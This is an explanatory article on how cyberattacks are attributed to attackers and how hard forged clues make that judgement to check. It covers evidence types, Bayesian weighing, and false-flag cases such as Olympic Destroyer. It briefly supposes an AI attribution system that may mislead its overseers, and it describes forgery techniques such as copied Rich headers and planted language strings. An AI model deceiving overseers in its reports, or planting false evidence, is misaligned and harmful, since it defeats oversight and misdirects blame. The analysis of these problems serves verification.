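# Can overseers verify an AI system's claims about who is behind a cyberattack?

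## What does it mean to say who is behind a cyberattack?

In computer security, attribution is a judgement about who carried out a cyberattack or who is responsible for it. Governments make these judgements before they impose sanctions or bring charges, and security companies make them to warn customers what an attacker may do next. In July 2026, the United Kingdom and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), for a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

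People have done most of this work so far, but AI systems have begun to do parts of it. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that reads evidence from an attack alongside reports on past ones, then names the likely attacker and explains the choice. The overseer, the person or institution that decides whether to rely on such an answer, first needs to know what the answer means, because "who did it" can refer to several things.

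### From a break-in to a name

In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, a security firm whose SecurID system many governments and businesses used. According to *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the intruders first sent small groups of low-level employees an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan". One employee retrieved it from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which contained code that gave the intruders access to the system. They then moved through the network to more valuable computers. Analysts call whoever carries out such an intrusion a threat actor, whether it is a lone person, a criminal gang or a state agency.

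The intruders then usually install malware, which is software written to spy or do damage. The malware contacts a command-and-control server, a computer the attacker uses to send instructions to the infected machines and collect data from them. An investigation typically begins when an automated scan finds a suspicious file or an employee complains that a computer is behaving oddly.

The suspicious file is an indicator of compromise, a concrete trace of an intrusion. Other common indicators are a server's network address and a file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Indicator of Compromise*, defines these traces as ones that "suggest" an attack, but they do not prove one. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* that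 a connection to a known malicious server does not guarantee that anything is wrong, because the server may be a hijacked machine that its owner still uses for legitimate work.

Investigators use one indicator to find others by searching the rest of the network, and other victims' networks, for the same addresses and hashes. They also study which tools the intruders bring, which commands they run, and the order in which they do things. These habits are the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, and a distinctive enough set of them can help identify the attacker.

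*Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) describes how analysts usually collect observations and connect them until they form a cluster that needs a label. This intrusion cluster is a set of incidents that analysts judge to be the work of one threat actor, whose real identity they may not know. Companies try not to name a cluster too early. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tracks activity first as a cluster, then as a temporary group, and gives it a permanent name only when it can see enough of the activity. Mandiant, a security firm now part of Google, labelled the intruders in the 2020 SolarWinds attack UNC2452, where UNC stands for "uncategorized". Mandiant took many months to merge that cluster with an older one, APT29, according to *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023).

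Readers can easily mistake a label like APT29 for the name of an organisation. To prevent this, the security firm Secureworks, in *Threat Groups*, uses "threat groups" for clusters of observed activity and "threat actors" for real people and organisations, and warns that the two do not always match one to one. For example, analysts attributed intrusions that used the Winnti malware to a Winnti Group, but later discovered that several threat actors had been using it.

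The companies also disagree on where one cluster stops and another starts. Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 threat actor names, grouped them using published lists of aliases, and ended up with 977 supposedly distinct entities. They found that some of the listed equivalences were plainly wrong and others were impossible to verify. When Google replaced its own labels in July 2026 (APT29 became ICE RELIC), Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) conceded that no two organisations see the same data, so exact comparisons between the groups they track are rarely possible. An overseer who hears "APT29" from an AI system therefore has to ask which organisation's definition it is using.

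### The machine, the person and the party to blame

Most attribution stops at the cluster. Collier and Ronis note that researchers rarely go on to name individuals or organisations, and a company that only wants to block an attacker may not need them to. Going further means deciding whom or what to identify. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin (2016) distinguishes three possible answers: the machine the attack came from, the perpetrator who set it in motion (often a person at a keyboard, sometimes an organisation), and the party ultimately responsible.

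Lin invents a case to show how far apart they can be. An intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, and the intruder reached Karen's computer from another one in Greece. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, is at the keyboard in Greece. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior FSB operative. Two weeks earlier, over dinner, Ivan told Sergey about having problems with a Defense Department facility in San Francisco, but neither mentioned computers.

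Investigators looking for the machine start with the address of Karen's computer, which is in the victim's records. They subpoena Karen's internet provider for the customer's name, then get a warrant to search the computer, where they find malware that periodically contacts an address in Greece. Any of these steps can fail. The provider may keep its records only briefly, or the next computer may be in a country that refuses to help. In the Polish case, *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reports that investigators identified the device the attacker had worked from, an industrial controller with a built-in cellular modem. The device was damaged, and a laboratory could not recover any data from it.

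Identifying the computer used in an attack doesn't establish who was using it. Lin compares this to a road death in which the police know that John Doe's car killed a pedestrian but not whether Doe was driving. In the story, somebody could have stolen George's login. To link George to the keyboard, the investigators need evidence that isn't on any of the computers along the route. They find it in a private Chinese forum that US intelligence has infiltrated, where George asked about the facility's security eight days before the attack.

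A cyberattack may have nobody at the keyboard. In the version of the essay that the Hoover Institution published, Lin allows that the perpetrator could be a program that someone set to run on its own. That was a remote possibility in 2016, but in November 2026 Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used an AI system to run the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). In such a case, the perpetrator is whoever launched the system, and that person may have typed very little of what investigators later find.

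Lin's last answer concerns blame, which facts alone cannot determine. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for holding Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible for George's attack. More forensic work would not help to choose among them, because there is no agreed rule for assigning responsibility. Lin borrows a scale from the scholar Jason Healey that runs from a state that forbids hacking but cannot stop it, through states that tolerate, encourage or direct it, to a state that does the hacking itself. Governments have not agreed where on that scale responsibility begins. So an AI system that reported "Russia did it" would be making both a factual and a political judgement, and the overseer would have to separate the two.

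A real investigation can attempt all three answers. Lin's example is Mandiant's 2013 report on a group it called APT1. To identify the machines, Mandiant relied on heavy traffic from blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and on the intruders' keyboard settings, which were mostly simplified Chinese. To identify the people, it profiled several operators but could not be sure of their real names. It named Unit 61398 of the Chinese army as the responsible party, since the unit's mission, resources and location matched the group's. Mandiant expressed high confidence in this conclusion but acknowledged one other possibility, that a different secret and well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had run the same kind of campaign for years just outside the unit's gates. Few readers are likely to have believed this, but the published evidence did not strictly rule it out.

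### Why "how" is easier to answer than "who"

Lin distinguishes kinds of answer, and Rid and Buchanan divide the work of reaching them into three levels. They call their scheme the Q Model because good attribution depends on asking the right questions. At the tactical level, investigators try to establish how the attack was carried out technically. At the operational level, they try to establish the attack's overall design and the profile of an attacker able to mount it. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why they did it. In the RSA case, the booby-trapped spreadsheet belongs to the tactical level. The operational level includes the discovery that the break-in was one stage of something larger, since intruders reportedly used what they had taken from RSA to get into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The strategic question is who wanted a defence contractor's secrets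 and why.

Rid and Buchanan argue that uncertainty is likely to grow as the analysis moves from the technical to the political. Investigators can take a malicious spreadsheet apart to establish how it worked. But code seldom reveals what its author wanted, so investigators have to propose a motive and test it against whatever else they know, which involves more assumptions.

Other sources can make up for some of the loss. In the late 1990s, foreign spies broke into the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in a campaign that investigators named Moonlight Maze. The traces on the computers were not enough to identify them, so the Defense Department also used intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead images of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. The combined evidence allowed investigators to attribute the break-ins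 to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call "a reasonable level of certainty".

The rule has exceptions. Rid and Buchanan themselves acknowledge that a criminal's wish for money is easier to recognise than a political aim. Collier and Ronis observe that a team may be highly confident that a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but much less sure which Russian group carried it out. A broad answer about the sponsor can therefore be safer than a narrow one about the group, even though the sponsor is at a higher level of the model.

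The security firm ESET and CERT Polska both linked the December cyberattack on Poland's power grid to Russia, but they named different groups. ESET attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a Russia-aligned group, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid*. CERT Polska instead pointed to a cluster that other organisations call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly and that the FBI had connected to the FSB's Centre 16. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* records the debate that followed and CERT Polska's acknowledgement that nobody had publicly attributed destructive activity to that cluster before.

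### What the overseer has to check

Suppose the investigator is an AI system that names a culprit after examining more logs, malware and old reports than any team of people could read. The reason for using it is that it can examine so much evidence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may connect scattered information and notice similarities between attacks that people would miss. But an overseer who could retrace all of that work would hardly have needed the system, and the system may have reasons to mislead.

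For some kinds of work, it matters little whether the author is trusted. A program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, and if every step holds, the theorem holds no matter who wrote the proof. People can also test a computer program on cases where they already know the right output, though this is a weaker check. An attribution claim, which names an attacker and states the evidence and how certain the conclusion is, concerns a past event that somebody tried to hide. The attacker in Lin's San Francisco example is known because Lin invented the case, but in real cases the true answer is often never confirmed.

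Events sometimes partly confirm an attribution. US prosecutors charged twelve officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the break-in at the Democratic National Committee. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* describes how the indictment linked the parts of the operation through reused servers and the single pool of cryptocurrency that paid for them. The case is unusually detailed, but it is only the prosecution's side, which no court tests unless the accused come to trial.

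The attackers' reaction to being exposed is another clue. After the security firm Kaspersky exposed an espionage operation called Careto in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour, according to Rid and Buchanan. This is good evidence that Kaspersky had found a live operation, but poor evidence of who ran it. The people behind two other campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, also withdrew after Kaspersky reported on them, even though those reports did not name even a suspected country.

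Without confirmed answers, an overseer cannot measure how often an AI system names the right attacker, the way one can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. Past cases have accepted culprits, but usually because an earlier analyst judged them responsible. An AI system that gives the accepted answer therefore shows that it agrees with analysts, and where they were wrong, it will be marked correct for repeating their mistake.

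An overseer can at least divide an AI system's attribution claim into observations, links between them, a named group, a sponsor, and a stated certainty. People made ESET's claim about Poland, but it has the same parts. The main observation was DynoWiper, malware built to destroy data. The link was a strong overlap with earlier destructive malware that ESET had analysed. The named group was Sandworm, and the stated certainty was medium confidence. On the sponsor, ESET said only that the group was "Russia-aligned", without saying that the Russian state ordered the attack.

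Some of these parts are easier to check than others. Anyone with a copy of DynoWiper can examine what it does, but judging the overlap takes a large collection of older malware and knowledge of how often unrelated attackers produce similar code. ESET and CERT Polska could agree on every observation and still name different groups, but at least one of them is wrong unless the two groups worked together.

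## What evidence points to an attacker, and how easily is it forged?

Clues can all point to one country without identifying the attacker. The Cipher Brief, a US national security news site, gives the example of intruders who work during Moscow business hours, use a Russian internet address and type on a Cyrillic keyboard. Any hacker in Russia could leave those traces, with or without the government's support, and so could someone elsewhere trying to look Russian.

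So a clue can fail because too many people fit it, or because somebody planted it. Timo Steffens, who began tracking hackers at Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, wrote *Attribution of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) about the mistakes attackers make and the traces they leave. An advanced persistent threat (APT, as in APT29) is a group that runs long campaigns against chosen targets. Steffens told the journalist Lindsey O'Donnell-Welch in *Q and A* that the book sorts evidence by source: malware, infrastructure, control servers, telemetry (reports that security products send back from customers' machines), intelligence and *cui bono* (who benefits). The source matters because forgers can alter only the evidence they can access.

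### Addresses and domains

Analysts collect the internet addresses that malware contacts, the domain names that lead to those addresses, and any record of who registered or paid for them. Attackers tend to reuse servers to save money and effort, so when malware in two victims' networks contacts the same server, analysts suspect that the same attacker is behind both intrusions.

What else they can learn depends on how the attacker got the server. Rid and Buchanan point out that an attacker may hijack a computer, rent one or own one. A rental company may have registration details and logs, and a computer that the attacker owns may reveal a physical location. A hijacked computer, like Karen's in Lin's story, mostly leads to another victim.

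A single address is weak evidence, since addresses change hands and unrelated customers often share a hosting company's machines. *Threat Attribution Framework*, from the security firm Trend Micro's business unit TrendAI, grades common kinds of evidence with a letter from A to F for the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A single address gets D4, meaning "not usually reliable" and "doubtful". Domain registration details are even weaker evidence. In The Record's *Cyber Attribution Is More Art Than Science*, Steffens says they are always fake, and that most people therefore no longer think of them as false flags.

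A forger can cheaply rent a server in the country they want to blame, and can easily write malware that contacts a server already associated with another group. Running the attack from that group's server is much harder, because the forger has to gain control of it. Evidence that the same people controlled a server in two attacks is therefore stronger than evidence that two pieces of malware contacted it.

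### Malware code and build traces

When a programmer turns code into a finished file, the software often adds details of the computer to the file, such as the time, folder names and language settings. These details can reveal the attacker's native language or user name, or even the operation's codename, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Know your enemy, know yourself* (2019). They are good evidence only if the attackers overlooked them, because anyone who can edit the file can change them.

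Analysts also compare the code with older malware. Much malware code is so common that a match means nothing, but Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and Duqu, a spying tool, shared important modules that were not widely available. Rid and Buchanan cite the security firm Symantec, which concluded that Duqu's creators had Stuxnet's source code, the form in which programmers write and edit a program. Anyone with a copy of Stuxnet could have reused pieces of the finished file, but a forger working from the source code would have had to steal it or get it from Stuxnet's creators.

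As with the Winnti malware, shared code can be genuine and still point to the wrong party. The security firm FireEye described "digital quartermasters", suppliers that provide the same software to several groups. Developers also take code with them when they change jobs, as Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch, and many attackers use tools that are free to download. TrendAI gives a grade of A2 to a custom malware loader, a program that installs other malware. It doesn't adjust grades during an investigation, so the loader keeps its A2 even if a second group has obtained a copy. Analysts consider that possibility in a later step, when they test rival explanations.

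Attackers do plant this kind of evidence. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016), by two Kaspersky researchers, reports that attackers "of medium-to-advanced skill" were already manipulating indicators to mislead investigators. Kaspersky's summary, *Threat actors master false flags tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (2016), lists false timestamps, language strings and malware among the methods.

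Attackers can pretend to be less skilled than they are, but faking skill they lack is harder than faking a timestamp. A beginner could not have written Stuxnet, for example, because building it required precise details of the Iranian centrifuges and probably some of the same machines to test it on. Rid and Buchanan infer that no private group, and few governments, could have built it. That leaves a short list of suspects, and planting text in the code could not have made an unskilled attacker a plausible addition.

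### Language, working hours and slips

Kaspersky's researchers found several signs of Spanish speakers in the Careto malware. The programmers' computers had Spanish language settings, one folder name contained the Spanish word for "tests", and an encryption key seemed to be a shortened Spanish curse. The researchers thought a non-native speaker would very rarely use such slang. But Rid and Buchanan consider both language settings and word choice relatively easy for a sophisticated forger to fake. Even if the Spanish was genuine, the programmers could have come from any of about twenty Spanish-speaking countries.

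Forgers often write the foreign language badly. Steffens told The Record about planted text with grammatical errors and poor machine translations. This is only slightly reassuring, because analysts would have mistaken a fluent forgery for genuine text. Current language models can also write fluent Spanish.

Working hours are another common clue. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking and described servers that were active during Shanghai business hours and switched off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed a different campaign to Russia because the attackers had built most of their malware during the Russian working day. But working hours can only point to a time zone, and Shanghai is in the same one as Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia.

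Rid and Buchanan call these working-hour patterns easy to fake, whereas Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch that they take more effort. They disagree less than it seems, because the hours can come from different records. A file's build time is stored in the file itself, so a forger can choose it. The victim's logs record when an intruder moved around the network, and the intruder doesn't control all the clocks. To fake those times, a team would have to work at night for months and take the right public holidays off. Steffens thinks this would deter people who want to spend the evening with their families. Software that runs unattended could easily keep such a schedule.

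A single slip can be stronger evidence than any of these patterns. A CrowdStrike researcher noticed that somebody using the nickname "cpyy" was involved in a series of break-ins, and registration data connected the nickname to a person named Chen Ping. An online photo album, with a folder called "office", showed military hats and buildings that the researcher matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, but they report that staff at FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas. Inventing years of blog posts and photographs in advance would take a lot of work, but it is easy to borrow the nickname of someone who already has them, so the link between the nickname and the attack needs the most careful checking.

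### Habits of working

Analysts value evidence of an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) because attackers change these less readily than they replace files and servers. Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats*, interviewed security practitioners and found that they put understanding an attacker's TTPs ahead of naming the group. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* gives the example of the Lazarus Group, which analysts link to North Korea. Its members offered employees of cryptocurrency companies highly paid jobs and persuaded them to install malicious applications. Analysts connected new campaigns to the group by this trick, which it repeated for years on different platforms.

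Some inferences from behaviour are subtler. Rid and Buchanan suggest that an attacker who keeps breaking into a target after succeeding once may belong to a large organisation whose departments don't coordinate. They also quote Richard Clarke, a former US security official, who thought Stuxnet felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had governed it, because it checked its targets so carefully to limit other damage. This is only an impression, and any author who wanted Stuxnet to stay hidden also had a reason to avoid damaging other machines.

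A public US government advisory now describes the job-offer trick, so anyone can copy it. To pass as Lazarus, an attacker would also have to behave like the group for the rest of the intrusion, including when something went wrong and there was no published example to follow. This takes more work than editing a file and requires knowing habits that the published reports may omit.

Steffens says analysts keep some of their methods unpublished for a time. A forger can't deliberately copy an attacker's habit that only one security company has noticed. But an overseer outside the company can't check that evidence, and publishing the habit so that others can check it also gives forgers something to imitate.

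### Choice of victims

Analysts examine who the victims were and what the intruders looked for. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, while stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. One espionage tool that became public in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". *Six Signals* describes a campaign called Salt Typhoon that targeted telecoms, government, transport, hotel and military networks. All of these hold information that spies want, so a gang known for robbing online shops would be an unlikely suspect.

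Many governments want the same secrets, which makes it harder to identify an attacker by motive. Small Wars Journal warns that asking who benefits can mislead when two states are in conflict and a third government imitates one of them to attack the other. The third government would need to forge very little, because the conflict already gives the state it imitates a motive. Hiding the aim of an attack is harder. An attacker who wants a particular company's designs has to break into that company, and can disguise that aim only by attacking other victims as well.

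How investigators interpret this evidence also depends heavily on what they already expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few Shia activists in Saudi Arabia had attacked the state oil company. Prejudice might lead the investigators to assume that Iran had ordered the attack, even if the evidence showed no such link.

### Intercepts, payments and seized servers

Linking a cluster to a named person or agency tends to require warrants, intercepted communications or human sources. DomainTools, a company that analyses internet domains, points out that most of these are available only to governments. Steffens writes that security companies have hundreds of thousands of sensors on customers' machines, while governments can seize control servers and sometimes watch internet traffic.

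The indictment over the Democratic National Committee break-in shows what such records can add. Someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 and a site named DCLeaks had released stolen documents. Invented personas like these are among the easiest false flags to create. An expert interviewed on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2017) explains that a state can simply create a fake activist group online and have it claim the attack. But according to the prosecutors, the personas in this case used the same hosting as the break-in, so keeping them separate from the rest of the operation was evidently harder than creating them.

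Intercepts are harder to forge. The forger would have to stage a conversation on a channel the right agency was monitoring, and make it consistent with whatever else the agency had heard. Human sources can still lie without help from the attacker, and analysts can misunderstand a genuine conversation.

Secrecy is the greater difficulty for an overseer, because outsiders are often least able to examine the evidence that is hardest to forge. According to The Cipher Brief's *How spy agency hackers pose as anybody*, Kaspersky researchers who studied false flags believed that the main US and British signals intelligence agencies could attribute attacks with certainty but could not show how, and so had "the gift to attribute without being believed". The researchers presumably hadn't seen the agencies' secret evidence either, so they were only supposing that the agencies could be certain.

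### Moving around the diamond

Many investigators use the Diamond Model to organise their search from one clue to the next. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013) described it for the US Defense Department in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*. The model treats each step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability, such as malware, over some infrastructure against a victim. These four features are the corners of the diamond, and analysts can follow the lines between them to get from one feature to another, which they call pivoting.

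Caltagirone and colleagues illustrate it in five moves:

1. A victim finds malware on its network.
2. Analysts take the malware apart and find the domain name that it contacts.
3. They look up the domain and get the address of the server behind it.
4. They search the victim's firewall logs for that address and find other infected machines.
5. They look up who registered the address, which may identify the adversary.

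The last move is the weakest, since registration details are so often false. But a false identity can still be useful if the attacker keeps using it. When a team called Command Five investigated a South Korean data breach, it traced domains in the malware to the name used to register them, then found other domains registered under that name, including some that had played no part in the attack. These links helped the team map the attacker's infrastructure without knowing who the attacker was. The model also separates the operator of an intrusion from the customer who benefits, much as Lin separates the perpetrator from the party responsible.

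The model's formal version represents an event as a list of pairs, each containing a feature and an "independent confidence value". Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave that value undefined so that each organisation can decide what it means. Rid and Buchanan warn that the mathematical notation "may imply an exaggerated degree of precision", and more generally that abstraction can hide a lack of insight.

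In these five moves, the adversary's identity depends on the address, which depends on the domain, which came from one piece of malware. If the attacker had put a decoy domain in the malware, every later move would concern the wrong server. Errors accumulate even without deception. If each of the three inferences from malware to adversary is 90% likely to be right when the previous one is, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. An analyst who wrote "90%" beside each corner would make the result look more certain than it is. The firewall logs don't help identify the adversary, because they record which machines contacted the server but not who ran it.

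### What a clue is worth if others may have planted it

A more careful way to weigh a clue is to calculate its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the suspect carried out the attack than if someone else did. Suppose investigators find a piece of code that appears in 90% of group X's attacks and, by coincidence, in 0.1% of attacks by others. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 0.1, or 900.

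The ratio says how far to revise a belief, so investigators also need a starting point. Suppose that, before finding the code, they thought there was a 20% chance that X was responsible. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule for updating, known as Bayes' rule, is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = 0.25 × 900 = 225

Odds of 225 to 1 are a probability of about 99.6%, which most people would regard as settling the matter.

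Now suppose other attackers plant this code 10% of the time to frame X. If X is innocent, the chance of finding the code is the 10% plus the occasional coincidence, or about 10.1%. The ratio falls from 900 to about 9, even though the code is the same. The new odds are a little over 2 to 1, so belief that X is responsible reaches only about 69%. The table shows how quickly the code's value as evidence falls as planting becomes more common.

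| How often other attackers plant the clue | Likelihood ratio | Belief in X, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 900 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% of the time | 450 | 99.1% |
| 1% of the time | 82 | 95% |
| 10% of the time | 9 | 69% |
| 50% of the time | 1.8 | 31% |

Better forensic work on the code would barely change the 69%. Even if a laboratory proved that the match never happened by coincidence, the ratio would still be only 9, because nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that someone else planted the code. A clue that others are less likely to plant would help, which is why it matters so much how hard a clue is to forge.

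Nobody knows the true planting rate, since investigators can count only the forgeries they detect. The rate also varies from case to case. A forger has most reason to frame a suspect whom people will readily believe guilty, so planted evidence is most likely to appear where it confirms existing suspicions. The 10% is an assumption, so Rid and Buchanan's warning about false precision applies here too. The arithmetic does show how much depends on that assumption, and an overseer can ask any analyst, human or AI, what rate they assumed.

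### When several clues count as one

Investigators usually have more than one clue. If a second clue also has a ratio of 9 and is independent of the first, they can multiply the ratios to get 81, which raises belief in X from 20% to about 95%. A third such clue would raise it above 99%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, when X is innocent, finding one clue doesn't change the chance of finding the other. Suppose that both clues are in the same file and that anyone who plants one plants both. If X is innocent, the chance of finding both is then still about 10%, not the 1% that multiplication assumes. The combined ratio is therefore at most about 9, and belief that X is responsible stays at 69% at most. If a forger always planted twenty clues together, finding all twenty would be no stronger evidence against X than finding one.

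Clues from a single file are usually not separate evidence, because anyone who can change its timestamps, folder names or language settings can generally change them all. Likewise, someone with full control of a server can alter its tools, settings and login records together.

Clues from different places are better, but they are independent only if no single deceiver could have produced them all. A hosting company's billing records and a victim's logs are on computers that different people run, but an attacker who rents a server under a Russian name and works Moscow hours puts misleading information into both without tampering with either.

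Clues can also be dependent when nobody has forged anything. Most hackers in Moscow work Moscow hours, and many have Russian addresses and Cyrillic keyboards. If genuine, these three clues help distinguish Russians from Brazilians, but they do almost nothing to distinguish Russian military intelligence from a criminal in the same city. A fourth clue of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Analysts can create dependence themselves by counting one fact twice. *Six Signals* notes that a code-signing certificate, which vouches for who published a program, is evidence about both the attacker's tools and identity. Counting it under both headings does not make it two independent pieces of evidence. Reusing earlier conclusions causes a similar problem. Steffens describes how analysts link a new attack to a group such as APT28 and then rely on previous reports about who APT28 is. Five reports that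 do this may share one original judgement, and an error in it would make all five wrong.

Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch that there were no documented cases of attackers planting false evidence consistently across every part of an operation. Steffens told The Record that they concentrate on one or two kinds of evidence, and often choose the malware because that is where the security industry looks. A perfect forgery would go undetected, so it would not appear among the documented cases. Still, an attacker forging an entire operation would have to fake the code, working hours, habits and money trail, and one inconsistency could expose the rest.

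If an AI system gives an overseer twenty matching clues, the overseer can therefore begin by asking how many separate things a forger would have had to control. If all twenty came from one malware sample, the forger may have needed to control only that sample. If the AI system alone collected and stored the evidence, the overseer is also relying on a single source, however many sources the system lists.

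## How were past false flags found out?

Steffens says forgers usually fake only one or two kinds of evidence. If so, the genuine evidence may contradict the fakes. Investigators have exposed false flags by finding such contradictions, though in some cases they also needed access to the attackers' own computers. An attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics is the clearest example, because outsiders can repeat the main test.

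### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the official website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. Within days, research teams had variously blamed Russia, China and North Korea, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018).

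There was some evidence against each suspect, and Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, reviewed it later that month. The North Korean suspect was the Lazarus Group. Olympic Destroyer erased large files by overwriting only the first 4,096 bytes, as did a program used by Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. Two Chinese groups came under suspicion because the security firm Intezer found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by APT3, and that one function matched malware seen only in APT10's attacks. The malware also spread through networks much like NotPetya, a 2017 attack that analysts suspected Russia of carrying out.

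None of this evidence was conclusive. The APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, a free program anyone can download, and published reports had already described the Bluenoroff code. Cisco Talos called the evidence contradictory and did not attribute the attack to anyone.

Kaspersky had a much stronger clue in a part of the file called the Rich header. When Microsoft's standard tools join a Windows program's pieces of code into one file, they add this short record of which tools and versions produced the pieces, and how many came from each. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that erased files, was identical to the one in a Bluenoroff program. Kaspersky knew of no other file, harmless or malicious, with the same header.

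Kaspersky gave two accounts of how its researchers reacted. In Kaspersky's press release, the match and some similar habits led them to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. In Kaspersky's technical report, they found the match on 13 February, thought it "too good to be true" and suspected a false flag from the beginning. They kept looking because the motive, and some of what they saw at an affected site in South Korea, did not fit Lazarus. They then compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe:

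1. They decoded the header. It described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of Microsoft programming tools from the 1990s, out of three source files in the language C++. That was an accurate description of the Bluenoroff program.
2. They examined the wiper's code. It referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it started up with a routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
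3. They used Visual Studio 2010 to build an almost identical program from the wiper's reconstructed code. The new header listed different tools and different quantities, including 14 C++ pieces instead of three.

Microsoft's tools could not have written that header for that code, so somebody had copied it from the Bluenoroff program. A second version of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its header appeared genuine. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and it shut computers down without the original's one-hour delay. Kaspersky suggests the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header. The timestamp could also be false, but the mismatch in the first file does not depend on it.

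Kaspersky's researchers became suspicious with the help of a hotel in Pyeongchang, which gave them administrator access to an affected server. They needed only the wiper and the Bluenoroff program to prove the forgery, and they published the hashes of both files so that others could find them. Kaspersky is based in Moscow, and Russia was one of the suspects, so it helps that readers who distrust the company can repeat the test.

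The test discredited the clue but didn't clear Lazarus. The group could in principle have pasted its own old header into a new program to look framed, which would be odd, but nothing in the file rules it out. The test also didn't identify the forger. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that APT28, a Russian-speaking group also known as Sofacy, had used before. But any customer can pay for either, and Kaspersky did not conclude who was responsible.

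In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Security companies call this unit Sandworm. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), alleges that the officers imitated Lazarus's malware as part of a "false flag" operation, and that two of them, Andrienko and Pliskin, developed components of Olympic Destroyer. As a motive, it cites a doping scandal that had prevented Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), issued when the charges became public, blames the same unit and says it had tried to pass as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

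If the prosecutors are right, the resemblance to NotPetya was a real clue, because they accuse the same two officers of working on that malware too. The overlap with APT28 pointed to the wrong group but the right agency, the GRU. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* had already listed both APT28 and Sandworm as names associated with the GRU.

The indictment makes Russian responsibility much more likely, although the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) says the charges are "merely accusations". The press release also acknowledges help from the UK's intelligence services, Google and Cisco Talos, so the American and British statements are not independent evidence. Prosecutors may have taken their account of the false flag from the companies' published research. They could hardly have learned the programmers' names from that research, and the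 evidence they used to identify them is probably the most important in the case.

### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla is an espionage group that analysts have long suspected of working for Russia. In late 2017 and early 2018, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two advisories about Turla's use of two tools, Neuron and Nautilus, often on computers that also contained its Snake malware. A defender who had read the advisories and then found Neuron would have suspected Russia. But some of these infections had received connections from addresses that researchers had publicly linked to Iranian groups, so anyone who looked up those addresses would have suspected Iran instead.

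The NCSC does not name anyone who publicly blamed Iran for Turla's intrusions. But in June 2019, Symantec's *Waterbug* (the company's name for Turla) still wrongly described the tool Neuron as Turla's own.

Even so, Symantec had found a contradiction on one victim's network in the Middle East, where an apparently Iranian server had delivered an apparently Russian tool. A group that Symantec calls Crambus, and others call OilRig or APT34, had been on the network since at least November 2017. Press reports and other security companies linked this group to Iran. The first Turla tool appeared on a computer there on 11 January 2018. The next day, the same computer downloaded a heavily altered version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing program, from a server that Crambus was known to control. The program was inside a software wrapper that Symantec had seen only on Turla's malware.

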